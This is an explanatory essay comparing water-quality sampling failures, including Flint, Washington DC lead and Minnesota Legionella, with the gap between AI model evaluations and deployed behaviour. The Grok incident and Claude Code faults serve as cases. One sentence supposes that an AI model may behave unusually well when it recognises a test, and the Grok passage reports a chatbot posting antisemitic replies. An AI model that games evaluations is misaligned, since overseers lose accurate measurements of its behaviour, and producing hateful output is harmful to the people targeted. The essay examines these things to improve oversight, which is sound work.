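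Such accidents are not especially rare. US records from 1981 to 1998 include 57 outbreaks caused by cross-connections, with 9,734 illnesses. A separate EPA count found 459 backflow incidents and 12,093 illnesses from 1970 to 2001. Of the outbreaks that began in distribution systems, 51 percent came from cross-connections and back-suction, 39 percent from contamination after water main breaks and 10 percent from contaminated storage.

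Water in a storage tank can lose its disinfectant even when no birds or dirt can get in. Tanks hold much of their water in reserve for fires, and warm water can sit above cold without mixing, leaving stagnant zones with almost no disinfectant. EPA's *Use of Modeling to Protect Water Quality* describes a midwestern utility that simulated its tanks with EPANET, the agency's free software for modeling pipe networks. The utility then shut down one tank and found it easier to maintain disinfectant in the system.

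Even a perfect sample taken at the plant could not have revealed the wet football field or the antifreeze. Chlorine meters in the network are more likely to detect such contamination, because a sudden drop in chlorine may be the first sign that dirty water has entered.

### Stagnation inside the building

Premise plumbing combines most of these problems. Its pipes are narrow, the rooms around them are warm, and the water may stand overnight or, in an empty hospital wing, for weeks. Water heaters use up more of the disinfectant and can keep the water at temperatures where *Legionella* grows well.

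A recent outbreak in northern Minnesota shows how much can go wrong after water tests clean at the plant. Starting in April 2023, doctors in a city of just over 10,000 people confirmed one or two cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caused by *Legionella pneumophila*, every month for seven months. The state health department concluded in February 2024 that the public water supply was the only source the patients had in common. Of the 34 people eventually confirmed to have the disease, 30 were hospitalized and two died.

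The city pumped groundwater and did not disinfect it. Federal rules allowed this because the city's coliform tests routinely came back negative. The water was not especially old, since it spent at most two to three days in the mains.

Bledsoe, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Chloramine Disinfection of Community Water System on Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak*, sampled a city's water system twice before the city began adding chloramine in June 2024 and twice afterward. They never detected *L. pneumophila* in finished water at the plant. Before the city added chloramine, they grew it from 1 of 16 distribution system samples, at the lowest level the test could detect, but from 5 of 10 samples from plumbing in large buildings. Water from one hot tap had about 10,000 of the bacteria per litre.

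About 11 weeks after the change, one of six plumbing samples still tested positive by the same method. After 24 weeks, none did, and the city had no further cases. The researchers concluded that chloramine stopped the outbreak. The timing supports this conclusion, but they had no comparison city, they tested few buildings and no homes, and one building had already taken its own measures against *Legionella*.

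The groundwater also contained more usable organic carbon than the researchers expected, and they suspect that it fed the bacteria. Testing for that carbon at the plant, and considering the result together with the absence of disinfectant, could have identified the risk. But the tests the city had to pass were for coliforms, which weren't present.

### Washington, D.C.

The Washington Aqueduct, a division of the US Army Corps of Engineers, treats water from the Potomac River and sells it to the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority, which delivers it to the city. Washington's lead crisis began when the water suppliers switched the final disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine to reduce disinfection byproducts ahead of a new federal rule.

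Published accounts give different dates for the switch. *Lead and Children* (Samuels, 2009) dates it to 2000. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007) gives 2001 in its summary and 1 November 2002 in its main text. The November 2002 date is too late, because *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) reports that residents were drinking contaminated water from 2001 onward. The year 2000 fits the other evidence best.

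The water contained almost no lead when it left the plant or when it reached the street mains. But roughly 18 percent of the utility's 130,000 residences had lead service pipes, according to *Lead* (Adler, 2004). Scale had built up inside these pipes over decades. Free chlorine, a strong oxidant, had kept much of the lead in that scale as lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. After the switch to chloramine, a weaker oxidant, the lead dioxide gradually changed into forms that dissolve more easily, and the scale released lead that had been stable for years.

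According to Water & Wastes Digest (2007), the EPA-commissioned study *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) identified three likely major contributors to the lead problem: the switch to chloramine, low and unsteady pH in the distribution system, and an increase in chlorine in the mid-1990s to control microbes. The extra chlorine would have encouraged the kind of scale that chloramine later destabilised.

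The pH problem is a smaller example of the gap between plant and tap. In February 2000, EPA chose pH adjustment as the city's corrosion control. According to EPA's *IOCCT Designation Letter* (2004), the plant had to keep the pH of its finished water between 7.7 and 8.5. A reading at the plant could meet that requirement even if the pH drifted on the way to the lead pipes.

Lead at the taps peaked in early 2004. The 90th percentile of the homes sampled was 59 micrograms per litre, about four times the action level of 15 at the time. Of 6,170 addresses tested, 68 percent were above 15. That percentage probably overstates the problem across the city, because the utility tested for anyone who asked and people with lead pipes had more reason to ask. Still, lead levels exceeded 300 micrograms per litre in hundreds of homes, and 5,000 in a few homes and one school.

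The public did not learn the scale of the contamination until January 2004, when The Washington Post published it. An independent investigation that year found that the utility had excluded five high samples, which kept its official result within the limit.

#### Effects on children

Researchers disagreed for years about how much harm the water did. The city's health department tested the blood of 6,834 residents between February and July 2004, including 2,342 children under six. Guidotti and colleagues reported that 65 of these children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, then the official level of concern. Inspectors visited their homes and usually found another source of lead, most often old paint and dust. Lead levels in blood and tap water did not correlate in 107 children for whom both were measured.

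The paper also stressed that 46 of the 65 children with high blood lead lived in homes without lead service lines. But most of the children tested lived in such homes. Among the 361 children whose homes did have lead lines, 19 had high blood lead. That is 5.3 percent, more than double the 2.3 percent rate among the rest. This doesn't prove that the water was to blame, because houses with old pipes often have old paint too.

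The screening also came late. By early 2004 the utility had started giving out filters and advising families to run their taps before drinking, so a blood test that spring could easily miss the effect of water a child had drunk in 2002. Guidotti and colleagues cautioned that their study could not directly link lead in the water to lead in the blood.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2004 that the water might have caused a small increase in blood lead. It later clarified that a statement in that report came from a one-time survey and did not reflect worrying results from a separate multi-year study. Children in that study who lived in homes with lead pipes were more than twice as likely as other children in the city to have had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to CDC. When CDC reanalysed blood tests from 2003 with a larger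 dataset, it found levels that high in 6.0 percent of tests from homes with lead pipes and 2.0 percent from homes without them.

In 2009 Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and two colleagues published a comparison of blood lead in infants and toddlers before and after the change in treatment. The number with elevated levels had more than quadrupled, according to a summary by the environmental advocacy group EWG (2009). Edwards told Renner that the contamination had affected many hundreds of children at least.

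These findings conflict less than they seem to. Blood lead among the city's children as a whole had been falling for years and kept falling during the crisis. It could still have risen sharply among the youngest, some of whom drank formula made with tap water, if the danger from old paint was declining at the same time. The Edwards study also covered the years of greatest exposure, while the 2004 screening mostly came after the warnings. The evidence for harm to young children is strong, though no study measured how much lead each child drank.

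#### What could have revealed it

The agencies eventually added orthophosphate, a chemical that helps form a protective coating inside pipes. Lead levels fell, and the health department lifted its warnings in January 2006.

Sampling finished water could not have revealed the problem, because the lead was not in the water yet. Engineers at the plant might have found the problem by running chloraminated water through old, dug-up lead pipes for several months and measuring what came out. This would have tested the new water with the old scale, the combination that failed. In 2007 EPA began requiring utilities to seek approval, usually from the state, before making significant changes to treatment.

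Washington was not the only place where a change meant to improve the water at the source made it worse at the tap. In Greenville and Durham, North Carolina, a switch to a different chemical for removing fine dirt made the water corrode lead solder, and investigators linked the change to lead poisoning in children. At a public housing development in Maine, new equipment to remove arsenic raised lead levels at the taps above 1,000 micrograms per litre.

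### What outbreak records can show

Researchers mostly rely on outbreak reports, which CDC has collected since 1971, to learn how often these failures make people sick. The National Research Council committee used these reports to find that total outbreaks were falling while the share caused by distribution systems was growing. Between 1971 and 1998, faults in the distribution system caused 30 percent of 294 outbreaks in community water systems, with an average of 194 illnesses each. From 1999 to 2002, they caused 9 of 18 outbreaks.

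The share of outbreaks caused by pipes can rise even if the pipes improve. If outbreaks from poor treatment or bad source water fall from 28 to 9 while those from pipes fall from 12 to 9, the pipes' share grows from 30 to 50 percent. The recent numbers are also so small that attributing two of the 18 outbreaks to other causes instead of pipes would have lowered the share to 39 percent.

CDC then began counting *Legionella* outbreaks and separating faults inside buildings from those in the mains, so later figures aren't directly comparable with the committee's trend. For 2009 and 2010, *Surveillance for Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* (2013) attributed 12 percent of 33 outbreaks to distribution faults and 58 percent to *Legionella* in plumbing.

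CDC's figures for 2015 to 2020 point even more strongly to buildings. *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water*, by Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues, reports 214 outbreaks, 184 of them caused by *Legionella*.

| Outbreaks, 2015–2020 | *Legionella* | Intestinal infections | All outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 24 | 214 |
| Illnesses | 786 | 1,299 | 2,140 |
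| Hospital admissions | 544 | 10 | 563 |
| Deaths | 86 | 0 | 88 |

More than half of the outbreaks were in hospitals, nursing homes and other care facilities. For *Legionella* and similar bacteria, 73 percent of the contributing factors that investigators listed were inside the building or at the point of use, such as lukewarm water, weak disinfectant and ageing pipes.

The intestinal infections had quite different causes. Investigators knew the water source in 14 of these outbreaks, and in 13 it was a well, often one without disinfection. The largest outbreak made 693 people ill at an amusement park, where the well was badly built and its disinfection had long been inadequate. A competent check at the source could have found those faults. The case for testing in buildings is strongest for *Legionella*, and it does not justify less testing at wells.

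Kunz and colleagues report that *Legionella* outbreaks generally increased over the period, though their yearly counts show that most of the increase happened in a single year. The counts, which total the 160 outbreaks linked to public water systems, rose from 14 in 2015 to 31 in 2016, changed little through 2019, and fell to 18 in 2020, when the pandemic may have disrupted reporting.

Attributing the outbreaks to buildings is also uncertain. Investigators usually start with a cluster of patients from one building, so they look hardest at its plumbing and may overlook a fault in the mains. They reported no contributing factor for a third of the outbreaks. The most common factor listed for *Legionella* and similar bacteria was the presence of *Legionella* in the water system, which doesn't explain how it grew there. In the Minnesota outbreak, the bacteria multiplied in buildings, but the lack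 of disinfectant was a fault of the public supply. Researchers have also connected Legionnaires' disease in Flint, Michigan, to the city's public supply.

Health departments report outbreaks voluntarily, and only 28 states reported any in those six years. CDC estimates that waterborne germs kill about 6,630 Americans a year and links half of those deaths, roughly 3,300, to drinking water. The outbreak reports include only about 15 deaths a year. Most of the remaining deaths were presumably isolated cases, since an outbreak requires at least two.

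Slow poisoning is even harder to find in these records, which include just one outbreak from a chemical or toxin between 2015 and 2020. Lead in a private home affects few people at a time, and a child can have a harmful amount in her blood without any symptoms that would lead a doctor to suspect the water.

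## Sampling taps, and how a sample can mislead

A sample from the kitchen tap can reveal lead that no test at the treatment plant would find, but it can also miss lead that is there. Whoever plans the sampling must decide which homes to test, which litre to bottle, how long the water should stand first, how often to repeat the test, and how to reduce the readings to one number. Any of these decisions can change the result from a fail to a pass, even if the water is the same.

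### Which homes

Lead levels vary widely between houses, so the choice of homes to sample depends on the purpose of the test. A random sample estimates what residents in general are drinking. A sample from homes with lead pipes overstates lead levels across the city, but it gives an earlier warning that the water has begun to corrode those pipes. US rules favour homes with lead pipes because the main purpose of the sampling is to check corrosion control. Under the 1991 rule, a utility with lead service lines must take at least half of its samples from homes that have them, or sample every such home if there are too few.

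The mix of homes strongly affects the result. In *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, Pieper, Martin and colleagues used samples that residents of Flint, Michigan, took in August 2015, while the city's water was badly contaminated with lead. The researchers drew sets of 30 homes from these results, varied the share that had lead service lines, and calculated each set's 90th percentile, the level that about nine in ten samples do not exceed. The figures below are averages over ten sets, in parts per billion (ppb). For lead in water, 1 ppb is 1 microgram per litre.

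| Homes with lead service lines | 90th percentile (ppb) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| Half | 31.2 |
| All | 68.4 |

All three rows describe the same city in the same month. The last figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers had only 32 homes with lead lines to draw from, so any two sets of 30 would have been nearly identical. Even so, the differences between the rows are far too large to dismiss.

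### Which litre, and how long the water stands

Water standing in a pipe picks up lead from the stretch it touches. When someone opens the tap, the water comes out roughly in order, starting with the water nearest the tap. A pipe three quarters of an inch across holds a litre in every 3.5 metres or so, so the first litre comes from the faucet and the nearest few metres of pipe. The fifth litre comes from 14 to 17.5 metres back, which may be in the service line.

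The 1991 rule calls for a first-draw sample, which is the first litre from the tap after the water has stood for at least six hours. This is a fair test of faucets and indoor solder, but it can miss most of the lead from a service line. CDM Smith, an engineering firm, compared successive litres in 137 sets of samples from sites with lead lines in five water systems. The fifth litre contained two to four times as much lead as the first in 56 percent of the sets, and more than five times as much in another 18 percent. Always taking the fifth litre is still a compromise, because the water from the lead pipe might come out in the third litre in a small house and the eighth in a large one.

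Running the tap just before filling the bottle usually lowers the reading a great deal. *Metals in the drinking water of First Nations across Canada* reports lead above 10 ppb in 71 first-draw samples (4.7 percent), taken after the water had stood for four hours, but in only three households (0.2 percent) after five minutes of flushing. Canada's guideline at the time was 10 ppb in flushed water, so officially only those three households exceeded it. The current guideline is 5 ppb, in water taken at a random time of day or after standing for 30 minutes.

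A random daytime sample is closer to what a family drinks, while a sample taken after a six-hour wait is a harsher test of the pipes. Either can be reasonable. But a limit means little without its sampling instructions, because a limit of 10 on flushed water can easily be laxer than a limit of 15 on first-draw water.

Flushing a tap does not reliably protect the person drinking from it either. In the August 2015 samples from Flint, 13 percent of homes had more lead in the water after it had run for a minute than in the first litre. One home's water reached 1,051 ppb, probably because the flow had carried loose, lead-bearing rust out of the pipes.

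Flushing the tap before the six-hour wait can make a sample misleading in a less obvious way. A utility might tell residents to run the tap for five minutes in the evening and then leave it alone until morning. The sample still meets the six-hour requirement, but the flush has removed water that had stood for longer, along with some loose particles. Inspectors then measure lead under conditions that may be rare in the household's normal use. Similarly, an AI model may behave unusually well when it recognises a test.

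The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* describes a Chicago study that tested the same homes with and without the earlier flush. Readings were higher overall without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers pointed out that evening showers and dishwashing also flush the pipes. In New York City's schools, the original tests found 1 percent of outlets above 15 ppb, and retesting without flushing found nine times as many. But the schools had allowed up to two hours of flushing the night before the original tests, so these results are a poor guide to the effect of a five-minute flush.

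### How often

A utility normally samples for lead every six months. According to a fact sheet from EPA (2024), a utility with good results can sample once a year or once every three years instead, and a system serving 3,300 people or fewer can qualify for once every nine years. The minimum number of sites ranges from five in the smallest systems to 100 in any system serving more than 100,000 people, so a city of eight million doesn't have to sample more sites than a city of 200,000.

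Infrequent sampling is risky because lead in a single home can rise even while the city's water improves. Between August 2015 and March 2016, the median first-draw level in 156 Flint homes fell from 4.4 to 1.9 ppb, but in 15 percent of those homes the level rose by at least 5 ppb. Lead particles break loose irregularly, so one low result doesn't show that a home's water is safe.

Bacteria are even harder to detect, because contamination may last only a few days. Suppose dirty water enters through a broken main and affects 5 percent of the network for three days of a 30-day month. The utility takes 20 samples that month at random places and times. Each sample has a 5 percent chance of being in the right place and a 10 percent chance of being taken at the right time, so it has a 0.5 percent chance of detecting the contamination. The chance that at least one of the 20 detects it is 1 − 0.995²⁰,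 or about 10 percent. Doubling the number of samples raises that chance to only about 18 percent.

Even when a sample catches the contamination, the warning comes late, because the laboratory usually needs about a day to grow the bacteria. A late result can still prevent most of the damage from lead, since much of it comes from months or years of exposure. But a germ can make someone ill after one glass, so people may already be sick when the result arrives.

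### Percentiles and averages

The legal measure for lead is the 90th percentile of a utility's results. Under eCFR's *General requirements and action level*, the utility ranks its results from lowest to highest, multiplies the number of results by 0.9, and takes the result at that rank. With 100 samples, it takes the 90th.

Suppose 90 of 100 homes have 9 ppb or less, and the other ten have 200. The 90th-lowest result is at most 9, so the utility passes an action level of 10. It would also pass if the ten homes had 2,000 ppb. But if one more home had 200, the 90th-lowest result would be 200, far over the action level.

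This is sensible because the percentile is meant to test corrosion control across a whole system, and a flake of solder in one bottle shouldn't force a city to change its treatment. But a pass isn't evidence that the water is safe in each home, since a system can pass with dangerous water in one sampled home out of ten. The average would have shown the problem here, because the ten bad homes alone add 20 ppb to it.

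Averages can also hide bad water. If four sites have annual trihalomethane averages of 40, 50, 60 and 120 micrograms per litre, the system's average is 67.5, which meets the limit of 80, but the fourth site would fail if each were judged separately.

Under the older US rule, a utility passed if its running annual average across the whole system was no higher than the limit, then 100 micrograms per litre. It had to sample every three months, with at least four samples for each treatment plant and a quarter of them from places where the water had spent the longest time in the pipes. Marian Agnew, who represented herself in court, argued that quarterly tests were too infrequent and that averaging hid the peaks people were exposed to.

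A federal appeals court ruled against Agnew in *American Water Works Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1985), which predates the lead lawsuit of the same name. Judge Wald accepted EPA's view that trihalomethanes do their harm over a lifetime. Levels varied widely from day to day, and Agnew had cited no evidence that short peaks were especially harmful. Wald therefore found it reasonable to tolerate some variation.

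This reasoning works for averaging over time. Someone who drinks water with 120 micrograms per litre in summer and 40 in winter gets roughly the average of the two. It works much less well for averaging over places, because nobody drinks a blend of water from four neighbourhoods. The family at the fourth site drinks water with 120 micrograms per litre all year, however clean the water is at the other three sites.

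EPA stopped averaging across places in a rule it adopted in 2006. As the City of Flint's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2015) explains, each sampling location must now meet the limit on its own annual average. The court's argument supports only the averaging over time, which the rule kept.

A utility may also be tempted to alter a result that falls close to a legal threshold. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes economists' analysis of lead reports from 2011 to 2020. Before 2016, about 3 percent of medium-sized systems and 0.5 percent of small ones reported 90th percentiles exactly on a federal threshold, which counts as a pass. Even after allowing for ordinary rounding, the economists found this unlikely to be chance. After Flint became a national scandal, such results almost disappeared. The study doesn't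 prove fraud, but better pipes would not have removed only the results exactly on a threshold.

### Flint

For more than 45 years Flint bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. In the last years of that arrangement, the water contained orthophosphate, which limits corrosion. In April 2014 the city, under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched to water from the Flint River. It expected to save about $5 million over two years while it waited for a new pipeline to the lake. The river water was more corrosive, and the city added no corrosion inhibitor, although federal rules required a city of Flint's size to control corrosion.

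The city soon failed other tests. Miguel Del Toral, a regulations manager at EPA, listed three coliform violations in August and September 2014 and a trihalomethane violation that December. To lower the trihalomethanes, the city changed the chemical it used to remove organic matter, and the change made the water more likely to corrode lead.

In the city's official results, the 90th percentile for lead was 6 ppb in the second half of 2014 and 11 ppb in the first half of 2015, both below the action level of 15 ppb.

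#### The homes and the instructions

At least half of the samples should have come from homes with lead service lines. Pieper and colleagues checked the 2015 addresses against a database of the city's pipes and found that only seven of the 69 homes had them. A study found the database right in 82 percent of cases, so its errors can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large. City officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had lead pipes. The City of Flint acknowledged in *Flint CCR 2015* (2016), its annual water quality report to customers, that some of its sampling sites had not met the selection criteria.

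The instructions probably lowered the readings further. They told residents to run the cold water for at least five minutes and then let it stand for at least six hours. The city also supplied bottles with openings so narrow that residents had to run the tap gently to fill them, and a gentle flow probably dislodges fewer particles than a normal one.

In June 2015, Del Toral warned his superiors in *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* that the city's samples would probably not reflect the high lead levels. He wrote that the federal rule didn't specifically prohibit flushing taps before sampling, but that doing so defeated the rule's aim of testing under worst-case conditions.

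The city's own samples from LeeAnne Walters's home had contained 104 and 397 ppb of lead, even with the flushing. State officials blamed her plumbing, but EPA staff inspected the house and found that nearly all of the indoor plumbing was plastic. The pipe from the water main to the shut-off valve outside was lead. Samples taken at the house in April 2015 ranged from 200 to 13,200 ppb.

#### The two missing samples

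The city initially reported 71 results for the first half of 2015. The state told it to remove two of them, the 104 ppb result from Walters's home and a 20 ppb result from a business. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) lists all 71 values, so anyone can redo the calculation.

| Samples counted | Position of the 90th percentile | Result (ppb) | Samples above 15 ppb |
|---|---|---|---|
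| All 71 | 64th | 18 | 8 (11.3%) |
| 70, without the 104 | 63rd | 13 | 7 (10.0%) |
| 69, without both | 62nd | 11 | 6 (8.7%) |

Flint passed only because two samples were excluded; counting them would have put it over the action level and required it to warn the public and begin corrosion control.

Published versions of this calculation differ slightly. Langkjær-Bain gives almost 19 ppb before the removal and 12 after. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) puts the result at 15.5 ppb if the state had dropped only one sample, still above the action level. But 15.5 is the average of the 63rd and 64th results. The rule uses the 63rd result alone, which is 13, so removing either sample would have brought the result below the action level.

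Choosing different homes could have had the same effect as deleting samples. If the city had added nine samples from homes with no lead, the 72nd of its 80 results would also have been 13 ppb. The pool needed at least 35 homes with lead lines but had only seven, and this shortfall may therefore have done more to produce the pass than the two deletions.

The state gave a reason for each removal. Walters had a water filter, and the rules excluded homes with filters because filters might lower the readings. The other sample came from a business, and the rules called for homes. Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015) quotes the head of the state's environmental agency denying that it had dropped the tests on purpose. The reason for excluding the business sample is at least arguable, but the filter is a very weak reason for discarding the highest of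 the 71 results, since a filter should have lowered it.

The state's bigger fault was enforcing the criteria selectively. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that the low results deserved the same scrutiny, because some of those samples might also have come from businesses, or from homes with filters or without lead lines. An official task force later found that the state had misinterpreted and misapplied the lead rule. It wrote that the guidance on flushing and bottles, even if technically permissible, "was not designed to detect risks to public health".

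#### What independent sampling found

In August 2015, researchers from Virginia Tech and a team of residents led by Walters handed out 300 sampling kits. Residents returned 277, of which 268 gave valid results. The instructions asked them to let the water stand for at least six hours, then collect it from the tap at a normal flow. The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb, and 17 percent of homes had levels above 15 ppb.

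These homes weren't a random sample, because residents volunteered, and people who suspected a problem with their water had more reason to take part. But only 12 percent of the homes had lead service lines, far below the share the rule required. When Pieper and colleagues rebuilt the sample so that half of the homes had lead lines, the 90th percentile rose to 31.7 ppb. For sets made up only of homes with copper service lines, it was 10.7 ppb, close to the 11 ppb the city had reported.

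Walters and Marc Edwards, the Virginia Tech engineer who had worked on the Washington crisis, helped write the study, and both had publicly accused the authorities of getting the lead results wrong. The team's later results make it harder to attribute the finding to bias. By August 2017, using the same method, the team found a 90th percentile of 7.9 ppb, reasonably close to the state's 6 and 7 for that year.

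Flint returned to Detroit's water in October 2015 and began adding extra orthophosphate that December. According to State of Michigan figures, the official 90th percentile for lead then rose to 20 ppb in the first half of 2016, from the 11 ppb reported a year earlier. Yet in independent tests of the same 156 homes, the 90th percentile fell from 28.0 ppb in August 2015 to 22.4 ppb in March 2016. The official figure rose while lead levels were falling because officials had begun including sites that inspectors had confirmed as high-risk.

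### What the 2024 rule changes

In October 2024, EPA issued the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which rewrote the sampling requirements and lowered the action level for lead from 15 ppb to 10 ppb. The new level is already in the federal code, but utilities have until 1 November 2027 to comply and mostly follow the older rule until then.

| | Older rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lead action level | 15 ppb | 10 ppb |
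| Homes, where the utility has lead service lines | At least half with lead lines | Only sites with lead lines or lead plumbing, if there are enough |
| Water tested at sites with lead lines | First litre | First and fifth litres, counting the higher |
| Flushing before the six-hour wait | Not prohibited | Instructions may not call for it |

Instructions also must not tell residents to clean or remove the aerator, the small screen on the faucet where bits of lead can collect. Bottles must have an opening at least 40 millimetres wide. From 1 January 2028, most systems with lead service lines must sample with the new method every six months for at least a year, even if they had qualified to sample less often.

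The change in which homes are sampled could matter as much as the lower action level. In the Flint data, sampling only homes with lead lines, rather than a half-and-half mix, more than doubled the 90th-percentile lead level. Counting the fifth litre will often raise it further. Some cities that have passed for years will therefore probably fail in 2028 even if their water hasn't changed.

Under the new calculation, extra samples from low-risk homes can also no longer lower the percentile, as nine of them could have done in Flint. Suppose a utility must report 60 sites. It has 50 with lead lines or lead plumbing, and it also samples 12 from the next risk group, such as houses with a short lead connector, and 3 from the group below that. The first two groups provide 62 samples, which is enough, so the utility discards the other 3 and calculates the percentile from the highest 60 of the 62.

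States may still invalidate samples taken from the wrong sites or after too short a wait. Using that power evenly would have removed much of Flint's 2015 pool, but a state that used it only on inconvenient results could remove another reading like the 104. The rule gives regulators better criteria, but someone still has to check that they apply them to low readings too.

Michigan adopted the higher of the first- and fifth-litre lead readings as its measure before EPA did. By that measure, Flint's 90th-percentile lead level was between 3 and 6 ppb in each half-year from the start of 2019 to mid-2021, although the state could validate only 49 sites for two of those periods.

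The largest change in the 2024 rule requires most utilities to replace all the lead lines under their control within ten years of the compliance date, whatever the tap samples show. In *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024), EPA concluded from more than 30 years of experience that waiting for a high 90th percentile lead level before replacing lead lines does not protect people well enough. Water utilities have challenged the rule, and a federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

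Tap sampling will still be necessary after lead service lines are replaced, because a house with a new line can still have old lead solder. EPA cites research in which lead service lines contributed on average 50 to 75 percent of the lead at the tap, and the building's pipes and faucets contributed most of the rest.

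## Tracing what changes between the tested model and the model in use

Chlorine in a pipe decays on its own, but a model's weights stay the same unless someone alters them. If a model behaves differently months after its test, someone has replaced the weights, or the inputs, settings or software around them have changed.

The possibilities fit in one line:

y ~ P(y | x; w, s)

Here y is the model's answer, drawn at random from the answers it might give. The probability of each answer depends on x, the model's full input; w, its weights; and s, the settings and software that run it. The user's question is often a small part of x, which also includes the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages, stored documents and search results. A pre-deployment evaluation measures the answers to one set of inputs, with one set of weights, settings and software.

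An obvious check after any change is to send the original test questions to the live product and grade the answers as before. Whether this works depends on what changed, and so does who can detect the change. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a developer's own teams typically have full access to a model's internals and outside auditors have partial access, while independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs.

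| Change after the test | Who can usually see it | Would repeating the original test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Whoever wrote them | Only if the questions touch the affected behaviour |
| New settings or serving faults | The company running the model, if it looks | Often not, if the fault comes and goes |
| A different host | The host, but often neither developer nor deployer | Sometimes, and more often with long or exacting tasks |
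| An update to the weights | The developer | Only if the test covers what changed |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer, and the developer if it hosts the result | Only if the test covers what changed |
| Learning during use | Whoever runs the learning | Yes, but only for the weights of that day |
| New tools, data or permissions | The deployer, except for changes on the open web | Only if a question leads the model to use them |
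| Long conversations | Whoever keeps the full logs | Not if the test used single questions |
| Memory of past chats | The service provider and sometimes the user | Not if the test account was blank |
| New kinds of user | Whoever has data on usage | No |

### Changed instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around it added outdated instructions to its prompt. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

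xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and watching how the replies changed. It blamed a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others that told it to match the tone of the post and reply like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone meant adding more. The company blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports.

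Testing the model alone would therefore have found nothing wrong, but testing the live bot might have revealed the problem, especially if testers put their questions inside hateful threads. Some of the replies, though, came without that provocation.

xAI built both the model and the bot, so it could see the change. Outsiders mostly could not. The company publishes Grok's prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. A different change did. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. That change may also have contributed, so xAI's explanation could be incomplete.

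Most companies disclose less than xAI does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not open about the system prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its own apps but reportedly left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use.

A more ordinary instruction can also do damage. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt for its coding product, Claude Code, limiting it to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two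 models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

### Settings and faults in the serving software

Anthropic made two other changes to Claude Code that spring that caused complaints without altering its instructions.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Medium effort had given slightly worse results in the company's tests, but the answers came much faster and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

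On 26 March Anthropic introduced a fault while trying to save money on idle sessions. If a user came back after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

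InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds of the product than customers were. An outside auditor could also have been misled, because none of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anyone who repeated a test through the API would have found no change, while people using Claude Code had a worse product with the same model name.

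Customers with good records could see the effects. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude now tended more to edit code without researching it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms.

#### The three faults of 2025

The company had experienced a similar problem the previous summer, when three infrastructure faults overlapped. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes them in detail.

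From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company balanced its traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated among some users. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

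Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The last fault was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The serving software chooses each word of an answer from a ranked list of the most likely ones, and the bug sometimes dropped the top word from that list. This could depend on which operations ran just before, or on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

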